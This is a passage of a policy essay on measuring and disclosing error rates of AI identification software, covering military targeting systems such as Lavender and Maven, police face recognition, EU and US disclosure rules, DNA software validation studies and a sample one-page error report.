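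The rule of doubt sets no numerical threshold, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers it. Britain ratified the treaty on the understanding that only substantial doubt counts. Measuring the system's predictive value would at least show how much doubt there is. An officer who knows that one in ten selected people is not a militant, and knows nothing else about the person on the screen, should put the chance of a mistake at about 10%. A 20-second check of the person's sex seems unlikely to resolve that doubt.

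### What American testing rules cover

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the closest American equivalent of a validation standard. Its 2023 version requires testers to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Developers must retest a system after significant changes, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require anyone to publish measured error rates.

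It covers weapons, including software within a weapon that finds targets for an operator. But it doesn't clearly cover intelligence platforms that recommend targets to planners, who then assign them to ordinary missiles, even though these platforms' mistakes can be just as deadly.

Rules also need people to carry them out. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff roughly in half, to about 45. Erfan also describes deep cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would prevent such harm. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

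### Which military identifications could testers check?

How easily an army could obtain test samples with known answers depends on what the software reports:

| Output | Could testers know the true answer? |
|---|---|
| "Tank" | Yes. They can photograph real tanks, trucks and decoys in many conditions. |
| "Building in military use" | Usually, for a particular date, at sites that someone has inspected. |
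| "Member of an armed group" | Only for some people, such as prisoners whose role is well documented. |

The first two outputs suit a black-box study of the whole targeting procedure. Testers could add the files of 300 known schools and clinics to the sites that planners review before a war. They would choose hard cases, such as buildings next to bases or with outdated military labels, as fingerprint researchers chose lookalikes. If planners and their software approved none of the 300, the true rate of mistaken approvals for such sites would probably be below 1%. The testers would have to remove the files before anybody acted on them.

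Testing how well software identifies members of an armed group is much harder. Known members, such as prisoners and dead commanders with well-known careers, don't represent the junior members whom Lavender supposedly found. Testers could still measure part of the false positive rate by running the software on people whose civilian work has been independently verified, such as hospital staff. Marking many of them as members would reveal a problem, but marking none would be little evidence of how the software treats men with no regular job and an unusual pattern of phone calls.

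### Would the results help the enemy?

The obvious objection to publishing error rates is that enemies could exploit them. If an army published that its software misses 70% of tanks in snow, enemy commanders would move their tanks when it snows. This is a good reason to withhold some results, but not to avoid measuring them. Governments already give cleared officials access to secret weapons tests, and a parliamentary committee or an inspector with the same access could examine error rates.

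The risk of disclosure also depends on the type of error. An enemy can exploit a list of conditions in which the software misses tanks, but would gain much less from learning how often it wrongly marks a school. Secrecy is still a serious problem, because no one in a targeting cell has the motive to find faults in the evidence that a defendant's lawyers have in a criminal trial. An internal reviewer therefore needs real independence from the people who want the strike to go ahead.

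### How can anyone know whom a strike killed?

After a strike, witnesses may be dead or out of reach, and the attacker may control neither the site nor the records. The attacker may also count an unknown man among the dead as a militant, and so record a possible error as a success. In Somalia, Airwars estimated that American forces had killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the forces had confirmed five.

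The U.S. military sometimes acknowledges civilian casualties after later review. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) reported that a Pentagon review had acknowledged those deaths in Yemen the year before. A Pentagon official said publicly that computer vision had helped find the targets of a series of strikes in Iraq, and the military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child.

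An army could investigate a random sample of strikes in depth instead of only those that attract complaints. Some cases would remain unresolved, and the army would have to report them separately, like inconclusive answers in a firearms study. Suppose investigators resolve 200 of 300 strikes and find ten misidentifications. The error rate is 5% among the resolved cases, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, depending on the other 100. Even this wide range is more informative than a count of admitted mistakes. Tests before deployment would avoid the problem of unresolved cases for vehicles and buildings.

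### Enemies who change their appearance

Soldiers study how an enemy finds targets and try to defeat the method by hiding tanks under nets, building decoys and changing phones, so an error rate may be wrong two months after it was measured. Forensic scientists seldom face an entire population of suspects who do this.

This kind of change can also make civilians look more like militants. Suppose, using invented percentages, that before a war 40% of militants and 4% of other people change phones every few months. Changing phones is then useful evidence that someone is a militant, with a likelihood ratio of 10. During the war, people lose phones, share them or hand them to relatives. If 80% of militants and 40% of others now change phones that often, the ratio falls to 2. A system that still used the old ratio would overstate the evidence fivefold and mark many more civilians. One of +972's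 sources said that Gazans changed phones "all the time" in the war.

Testers can't predict every tactic an enemy will use, but armies can ask their own soldiers to try to fool the software, as Directive 3000.09 effectively requires, and can give each test result an expiry date. When the war changes faster than testers can work, officers can no longer rely on the last measured error rate to justify a strike, and they need evidence that doesn't depend on the software.

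### Is there time to check?

Validation takes place before the fighting, so it doesn't delay anyone in battle. One of +972's sources said that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". This is plainly true for a soldier under fire, and the law requires only checks that are feasible.

The argument is weaker for targets that an army selects in advance. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or about six weeks for 100 analysts working 60 hours a week. That is a lot of extra work, and some targets would move in the meantime. But an officer does not have to decide within seconds whether to attack a junior militant who is asleep at home. Time was short largely because of the number of people the army chose to attack and the number of analysts it assigned.

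Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success in the war with Iran. By July 2026, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

### Are people any better?

People also misidentify targets, and refusing to use software doesn't prevent their errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because grief and fear distort people's judgement but don't affect software.

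There is a case for measuring the errors of both software and human analysts under the same conditions. Bloomberg's figures for Maven are almost the only public comparison, and they show the analysts doing better, at least in 2024. An army could give the same past cases, with known answers, to two groups of planners, only one of which uses the software, and count each group's mistakes. This would be more useful than comparing software alone with people alone, because in practice they work together.

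The number of strikes matters too. Suppose planners without software strike 1,000 targets and misidentify 4% of them, making 40 mistakes. With software, they misidentify only 2% but strike 5,000 targets, making 100 mistakes. More people die by mistake, even though each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra 4,000 strikes achieved, which error rates don't measure.

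### Which error rate is tolerable?

A simple calculation reveals the values behind a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *B* the value of striking a lawful target and *H* the harm of killing someone who is not. On these terms alone, a strike does more good than harm only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

An officer who requires a probability of at least 90% that a target is a militant is therefore treating a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as sparing a militant. The last group in the invented table of ratings had a probability of 60%, so striking those people implies that a wrongful killing is at most 1.5 times as bad. Few governments would defend that ratio in public, but an army that lowers its threshold to fill a daily quota can adopt it without noticing.

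The calculation can only show what an army must already believe to accept a given cut-off. It leaves out the target's family and neighbours, whom a bomb may kill even if the identification is right. It also isn't a legal test, because a commander can't legally ignore real doubt or skip a feasible check just because the expected benefit is large.

The tolerable error rate will also differ between uses. Mistaking an abandoned tractor for a tank on an empty battlefield may waste a missile, but wrongly labelling a man in an apartment block could kill several families. A single limit for all targets would be too strict for the first use or too lenient for the second.

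The army must also be able to test whether a system meets any limit. If a government allows one misidentification in 1,000 strikes on homes, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without an error to support a claim that the system meets that limit. The reported check of Lavender covered several hundred people, too few to show this even if every selection had been correct. A check that found no errors in 300 cases would still be consistent with up to 370 mistakes among 37,000 people.

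Engineers can measure error rates, but they have no special authority to decide how many mistaken deaths are acceptable. The unit that produces targets is also a poor choice to decide this, because its superiors judge it by how many targets it finds. The best choice is probably a minister who answers to a legislature. The minister would set the limit in writing before the fighting and would have to approve any later change to the threshold or the definition. The people who bear most of the risk would still have no say, since they usually live in another country.

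International law could give them some protection. In November 2026, states met at the UN to decide whether to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. But Bot Mutiny reports that the UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. A treaty using that definition would not apply to Maven, and each government could still choose what error rate to accept in software that recommends whom to kill.

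## What must be disclosed today, and what would an adequate error report contain?

Police and border agencies face more disclosure rules than armies do, but most of these rules allow an arrest without anyone learning how often the software is wrong. The table shows the status of the rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does it require an error rate? | For which conditions? | Who sees it? |
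|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Main duties start in December 2027 | Yes, a "level of accuracy" | The intended use | The agency using the system |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | Stalled | No fixed requirement | The evidence in the case | The judge and both sides |
| Washington state law | In force since 2021 | Yes, for false matches | Not specified | The public |
| Virginia law | In force since 2022 | Yes, at least 98% true positives | One relevant NIST dataset is enough | Anyone who reads NIST's results |
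| Maryland law | In force since 2024 | No | None | The defendant sees the search results, but no error rate |
| Detroit settlement | In force since 2024 | No | None | Nobody |
| New Jersey court orders | Case by case | Sometimes | The search in the case | The defence |
| British legislation | Announced in November 2026 | Not yet | None yet | Nobody yet |
| ISO/IEC 19795 | Voluntary standard | Yes | Those of the test | Whoever receives the test report |

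### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk, which creates duties for the supplier and for the agency that uses it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the supplier to state the system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use. The instructions must also name the metrics behind that figure and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They need to cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

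This wording leaves suppliers a lot of freedom. A supplier could state in the instructions that the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches with custody photographs, and warn that blur reduces accuracy. That would arguably satisfy the article, but a detective with a blurred still would not learn the false positive identification rate or how much worse the software performs on such images. The technical standards meant to fill in the details are late, and may require more disclosure.

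The European Commission's *Article 14* also bars agencies from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the agencies most likely to detain someone, can be exempt if the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. "Separately" may mean that the second person must not know the first one's answer, but the article doesn't specify this. In the Mayfield case, the second examiner knew the first one's answer, and his agreement added little.

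Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or similar authority for permission, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers the ordinary case of an unknown thief on a shop camera.

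The same article forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output. A photo lineup might satisfy that rule, even though a lineup can repeat the software's mistake. Police must record every search in the case file, show the record to regulators on request and send them annual reports on their use of these systems. Neither the record nor the annual reports have to include an error rate. Police must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a case can take longer to reach trial.

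Most of these duties have not taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore wait almost three years for an accuracy statement.

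The ban on live scanning by police in public places has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* lists three exceptions, all requiring prior authorisation: searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats to life, and suspects in listed serious crimes.

None of these requirements covers targeting software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act still exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a police force bought the same product, only the police would be entitled to an accuracy statement.

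### Rules and court orders in the United States

American federal courts have no rule written for AI evidence. Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but a party may try to offer a machine's output without calling one. The version of proposed Rule 707 published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that an expert would otherwise have to present. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes its opening words.

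The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The committee then revised the text but did not recommend adopting it, according to its May *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the parent committee sent the proposal back for further study.

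Any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is now more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. The rule would require no particular error rate. It also wouldn't cover most face searches, because prosecutors seldom offer the match as evidence.

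Some states ask agencies for error rates. Washington, for example, requires agencies to publish a report on their face recognition software that covers its rate of false matches and explains what they will do about independently measured error rates above 1%. But the law doesn't specify whether the rate is per comparison or per search, and a rate far below 1% per comparison can still produce a false match in almost every search of a large gallery. More usefully, the state also requires agencies to test the software in operating conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, although police might argue that following a lead is not such a decision.

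Virginia lets police use only facial recognition software that found at least 98% of true matches on a relevant dataset in NIST's tests, with "minimal" variation between demographic groups. The law sets no limit on false positives, and without one the 98% requirement means little. A supplier can also qualify with results on good photographs, even if police will search with poor ones.

Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to tell a defendant which face recognition system police used, which databases they searched and which results they followed up. It also says a search result can't be the only basis for probable cause. The required disclosures don't include how often such searches go wrong.

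Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams addresses the mistake that led to his arrest, though it doesn't require an error rate either. Before officers put someone identified by a face search in a lineup, they must have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. These terms could prevent more wrongful arrests than an accuracy figure that officers never read, but they bind only one police force.

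Court orders can give the defence more than these laws do. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey robbery case, the defence asked for the software's error rates, whether these came from tests or real operations, the original and edited probe images, and the candidate list. An appeal court largely sided with the defence. The 2026 order in Tybear Miles's murder case also covered the identity of the software and how police had used it. But a judge can't order prosecutors to hand over an error rate that nobody has measured, and defendants can't request this information if they don't know about the search.

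### Britain and the international testing standard

The Home Office announced new laws in November 2026, but the announcement created no duties, so British police can still largely choose which error rates to publish. They do have one relevant duty under equality law, which is to take reasonable steps to check their software for racial or sex bias. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had broken the law by never doing this for its live facial recognition software. The judgment doesn't set a maximum error rate or require forces to publish what they find.

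ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard in several parts, sets out how to report biometric errors. It defines the error rates for comparisons and searches. Testers who follow it also describe the people and conditions in the test and report how often the software failed to process a sample. One part covers differences between demographic groups. Following the standard would remove much of the confusion over denominators, but it sets no pass mark, and nobody has to publish a test report unless a law or contract requires it.

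### How a laboratory can comply without informing anyone

A rule that requires testing doesn't ensure that the tests measure what matters. ASB 018, published in 2020, is an American standard for validating software that interprets DNA mixtures. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five validation reports by laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. The reports all concerned one program, STRmix, and totaled more than 280 pages. The researchers found no others in the public repository they used, although STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories use the program.

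The researchers listed everything that ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do, choosing the most lenient reading when the wording was ambiguous. They then looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports passed. Only Maryland's claimed to comply, and three were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have met it without changing anything.

The standard is meant to establish the kinds of DNA sample for which a laboratory can rely on the program. Jin and colleagues found that none of the laboratories used the failures they observed to set such limits. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The Maryland laboratory had never stated what error rate it would accept, but concluded that the program had performed as expected.

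Some tests also left out the analyst, who in casework has to estimate how many people contributed to a mixture. Maryland and Palm Beach County instead gave the program the true number. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these mistakes led to false negatives. An error rate measured with the true number is therefore probably too low for casework, and so is a face search error rate measured without the reviewer.

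Some samples were small. Maryland tested only 17 five-person mixtures. Even if a program gave the right answer for 17 independent mixtures, its true error rate could still be about one in six. Three of the five reports described no tests designed for mixtures of relatives, whose similar DNA makes false positives more likely. The reports also often left out details an outsider would need to check the results, such as the range of mixture proportions.

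Jin and colleagues blame the wording of ASB 018. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard doesn't define "sufficient" or require a pass mark. It calls for samples that represent the laboratory's casework but doesn't require the laboratory to describe it.

Compliance can still help persuade a judge. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting DNA software results. In two other federal cases, courts excluded STRmix-type results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had validated. A laboratory that states clear limits therefore gives defence lawyers an argument for exclusion, which may discourage laboratories from stating them.

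The study covered only five reports, which can't represent about a hundred laboratories, and an official auditor might read the standard more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this kind of software. The study shows that someone could read all five reports and still not know for which samples STRmix stops being accurate enough, but it doesn't show that STRmix is inaccurate.

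### Tying the proof to the weight of the decision

Afroze, a doctoral candidate in law, proposes a Forensic AI Evidence Standard that would make disclosure a condition of admitting AI output in court. It has four parts:

- a disclosure of the exact software version, its known failures, and its error rates for each relevant group, image quality and operating condition
- a log of every processing step, including the raw score and the threshold
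- a signed statement by a named expert who has checked that the case lies within the tested range, and whom the defence can cross-examine
- mutual recognition, under which an EU certificate would create a presumption of reliability in American federal courts that the other side could rebut

The requirements depend on how much weight the output carries. If it is the main evidence, all of them apply. If it is only a lead or supports other evidence, the disclosure and the expert's statement are still required, but the full log is required only if someone later relies on the output as proof. Afroze warns that a lead can shape everything that follows, and so wants the human review in those cases scrutinized at least as closely.

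It makes sense to require more proof for more serious decisions, but the proposal sets the requirement mainly by the output's role at trial. Angela Lipps spent 163 days in custody without a trial. Excluding a match penalizes no one if prosecutors never offer it in evidence, so the rule would also need to cover warrants and arrests. Police would also have to log every search from the start, since they can't know which ones will matter later.

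The proposal doesn't explicitly require upper bounds or the number of trials, so a supplier could report zero errors for a group of ten people. Mutual recognition also seems premature because the EU duties behind the certificate don't apply until December 2027, and the DNA reports show how a certificate could make weak tests seem more credible.

A better scale would base the evidence required on the consequences of a wrong identification. Police could look up a candidate's address on weak evidence, because the check does little harm and may reveal the mistake. To detain the candidate, they should need an error rate for the whole procedure, measured in conditions like those of the case, and evidence unrelated to the person's face. A lethal strike would require at least as much evidence about the particular target, since nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

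### A one-page error report

The following example is for an invented face search system. The bounds in brackets are one-sided 95% upper bounds.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Example Search 4.2.1, threshold 0.62 |
| Test | Independent laboratory, June 2026; gallery of 1,000,000 people |
| Test population | 3,000 adult volunteers, 500 in each of six groups; one shop-camera image of each |
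| Searches for people in the gallery | 810 of 3,000 missed: 27% (28%), counting refused images as misses |
| Searches for people not in the gallery | 9 of 2,850 returned a stranger: 0.32% (0.55%), leaving out refused images |
| Abstentions | The software refused 150 of the 3,000 images: no sharp ones, 20 medium and 130 poor. It refused 25 from each group. Users cannot override a refusal. |
| Likelihood ratios | Sharp images only. The highest ratio reported is 100. Of 1,000 pairs of each kind, 720 same-person and 2 different-person pairs reached it. Cllr was 0.22; the lowest achievable was 0.19. |
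| With two reviewers, person in the gallery | Correctly identified in 1,971 of 3,000 searches: 66%. Reviewers chose a stranger in 2: 0.07% (0.21%). |
| With two reviewers, person not in the gallery | Reviewers accepted a stranger in 4 of 2,850 searches: 0.14% (0.32%) |
| Predictive value with reviewers | 99.6% if 40% of the people sought are in the gallery; 83% if 1% are |
| Not tested | Faces under 18 pixels wide; heads turned more than 30°; masks or sunglasses; edited images; gallery photographs over 10 years old; children; close relatives; larger galleries |
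| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the software, threshold, cameras or review procedure changes |

A second table breaks down the software's errors, before any human review:

| Images or group | Missed when in the gallery | Stranger returned when not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp (60 pixels or more) | 20 of 1,000: 2.0% (2.9%) | 6 of 1,000: 0.6% (1.2%) |
| Medium (30–59 pixels) | 180 of 1,000: 18% (20%) | 3 of 980: 0.3% (0.8%) |
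| Poor (18–29 pixels) | 610 of 1,000: 61% (64%) | 0 of 870: 0% (0.3%) |
| Black women | 150 of 500: 30% (34%) | 5 of 475: 1.1% (2.2%) |
| Black men | 142 of 500: 28% (32%) | 1 of 475: 0.2% (1.0%) |
| Asian women | 133 of 500: 27% (30%) | 1 of 475: 0.2% (1.0%) |
| Asian men | 133 of 500: 27% (30%) | 1 of 475: 0.2% (1.0%) |
| White women | 127 of 500: 25% (29%) | 1 of 475: 0.2% (1.0%) |
| White men | 125 of 500: 25% (28%) | 0 of 475: 0% (0.6%) |

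The laboratory searched for each volunteer twice with the same image, once with an older photograph of that person in the gallery and once without, so each volunteer counts only once in each rate. The reviewers worked separately, and the laboratory mixed the test searches into their normal work so that they would not be more careful than usual.

### Which decisions could the figures support?

| Entry | Could support | Could not support |
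|---|---|---|
| Version, threshold and test | Checking whether the results apply to a particular search | Any conclusion about a newer version |
| Test population | Checking whether people like the suspect took part | Error rates for children |
| Misses | Deciding whether a search is worth running | Clearing someone because the search did not return them |
| Searches for absent people | Choosing a threshold | The probability that a particular candidate is the offender |
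| Rates by image quality | Looking for a better image before searching | Trusting a match because the image is poor |
| Rates by group | Raising the threshold or delaying use | A claim that the other five groups have equal error rates |
| Abstentions | Planning other ways to find the offender | Forcing a search with a refused image |
| Likelihood ratios | Weighing a sharp image of a suspect found by other means | The same ratio for a candidate whom the search selected |
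| Results with reviewers | Giving a name to a detective for further checks | An arrest without other evidence |
| Predictive value | Deciding how much other evidence to require | A probability for a case in which nobody knows how likely the offender is to be in the gallery |
| Conditions not tested | Telling a judge that the error rate is unknown | An estimate for those conditions |
| Expiry | Scheduling a new test | Use of the old figures after an update |

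Some entries would be misleading alone. The software returned no strangers for poor images, but it also missed 61% of the people who were in the gallery. The reviewers accepted four of the nine strangers the software returned, but nine is too few to measure their error rate well. A force that wanted a better estimate would have to show them more lookalikes.

The group results are a reason to act even though the numbers are small. If all six groups had the same true error rate, at least five of the nine false positives would involve Black women only about 1% of the time. The laboratory also had reason to check that group in advance, because the Cognitec test had found the highest rate among Black women.

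The predictive value is lower when the person sought is unlikely to be in the gallery, so police should be cautious in such cases. If only 1% of the people sought are in the gallery, 17% of the identifications are wrong, even after two reviewers have checked them. That rises to about 32% if the error rate for searches in which the person is absent is at its upper bound. Even a correct identification establishes only who is in the picture, so no entry in the report could justify a conviction by itself.

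### Would such tests cost too much?

The example needs 3,000 volunteers, over seven times as many as the National Physical Laboratory used. If each one cost £200 to recruit, photograph and process, the total would be £600,000, or about £2 for each of the 291,341 searches that British police ran in the year to March 2026. The £200 is a guess, but even at £1,000 per volunteer, the cost would be about £10 a search.

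Forces can share most of the work, and a laboratory can test several suppliers' software on the same images, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers. Each force would still need to test its own reviewers and cameras. A small force could start with fewer volunteers and accept wider bounds. It could also write "not tested" beside an entry, but it would then have to limit its use of the software to decisions that don't depend on that entry.

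Leaving errors undiscovered also costs money. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, and the American government paid Brandon Mayfield $2 million. These payments don't prove that testing would save money, since no test prevents every wrongful arrest.

### Would disclosure reveal trade secrets?

Testers can measure a system's error rates by running the software and counting its mistakes, without seeing the source code, which a supplier may have good commercial reasons to keep secret. None of the entries in the example reveals how the algorithm works. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a manufacturer might understandably want to keep information confidential, but held that this did not release the police from their own duty to check for bias. A police force's contract with the supplier can also give it the right to test the software and publish the results.

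The defence may need more than error rates. A programming fault might affect only an unusual kind of case that the test didn't include, and an expert could then need the code to find it. American courts have disagreed about whether developers must disclose their code. Afroze describes two cases, *Chubbs* and *Foley*, in which courts refused to make the developers of DNA software do so. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts examine the code without making it public. That seems a reasonable compromise, because it protects the developer from competitors and still lets the experts look for faults.

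### Would the numbers look more exact than they are?

This is the most serious of the three objections. Officers in Jacksonville Beach took "93% match" to mean near-certainty, and "0.14%" could mislead people in the same way. A vendor might quote it in a sales brochure without mentioning the gallery size or the untested conditions, and a prosecutor might present it as the probability that the defendant is innocent.

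The small counts are another reason for caution. As a rule of thumb, testers need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The example has nine false positives before review and four after it, so "roughly one or two in 1,000, and possibly three" describes the final rate better than 0.14%. The upper bound accounts for the uncertainty from small counts, but not for a change of camera or a gallery ten times larger.

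A better remedy than leaving out the numbers is to print the bound and the conditions beside every rate, and to write "unknown" where nobody has run a test. Without numbers, people would still have to interpret "match" or "highly accurate", which are even less informative. Before adopting such a report, a police force could show it to officers with invented cases and check whether they would arrest fewer of the wrong people.
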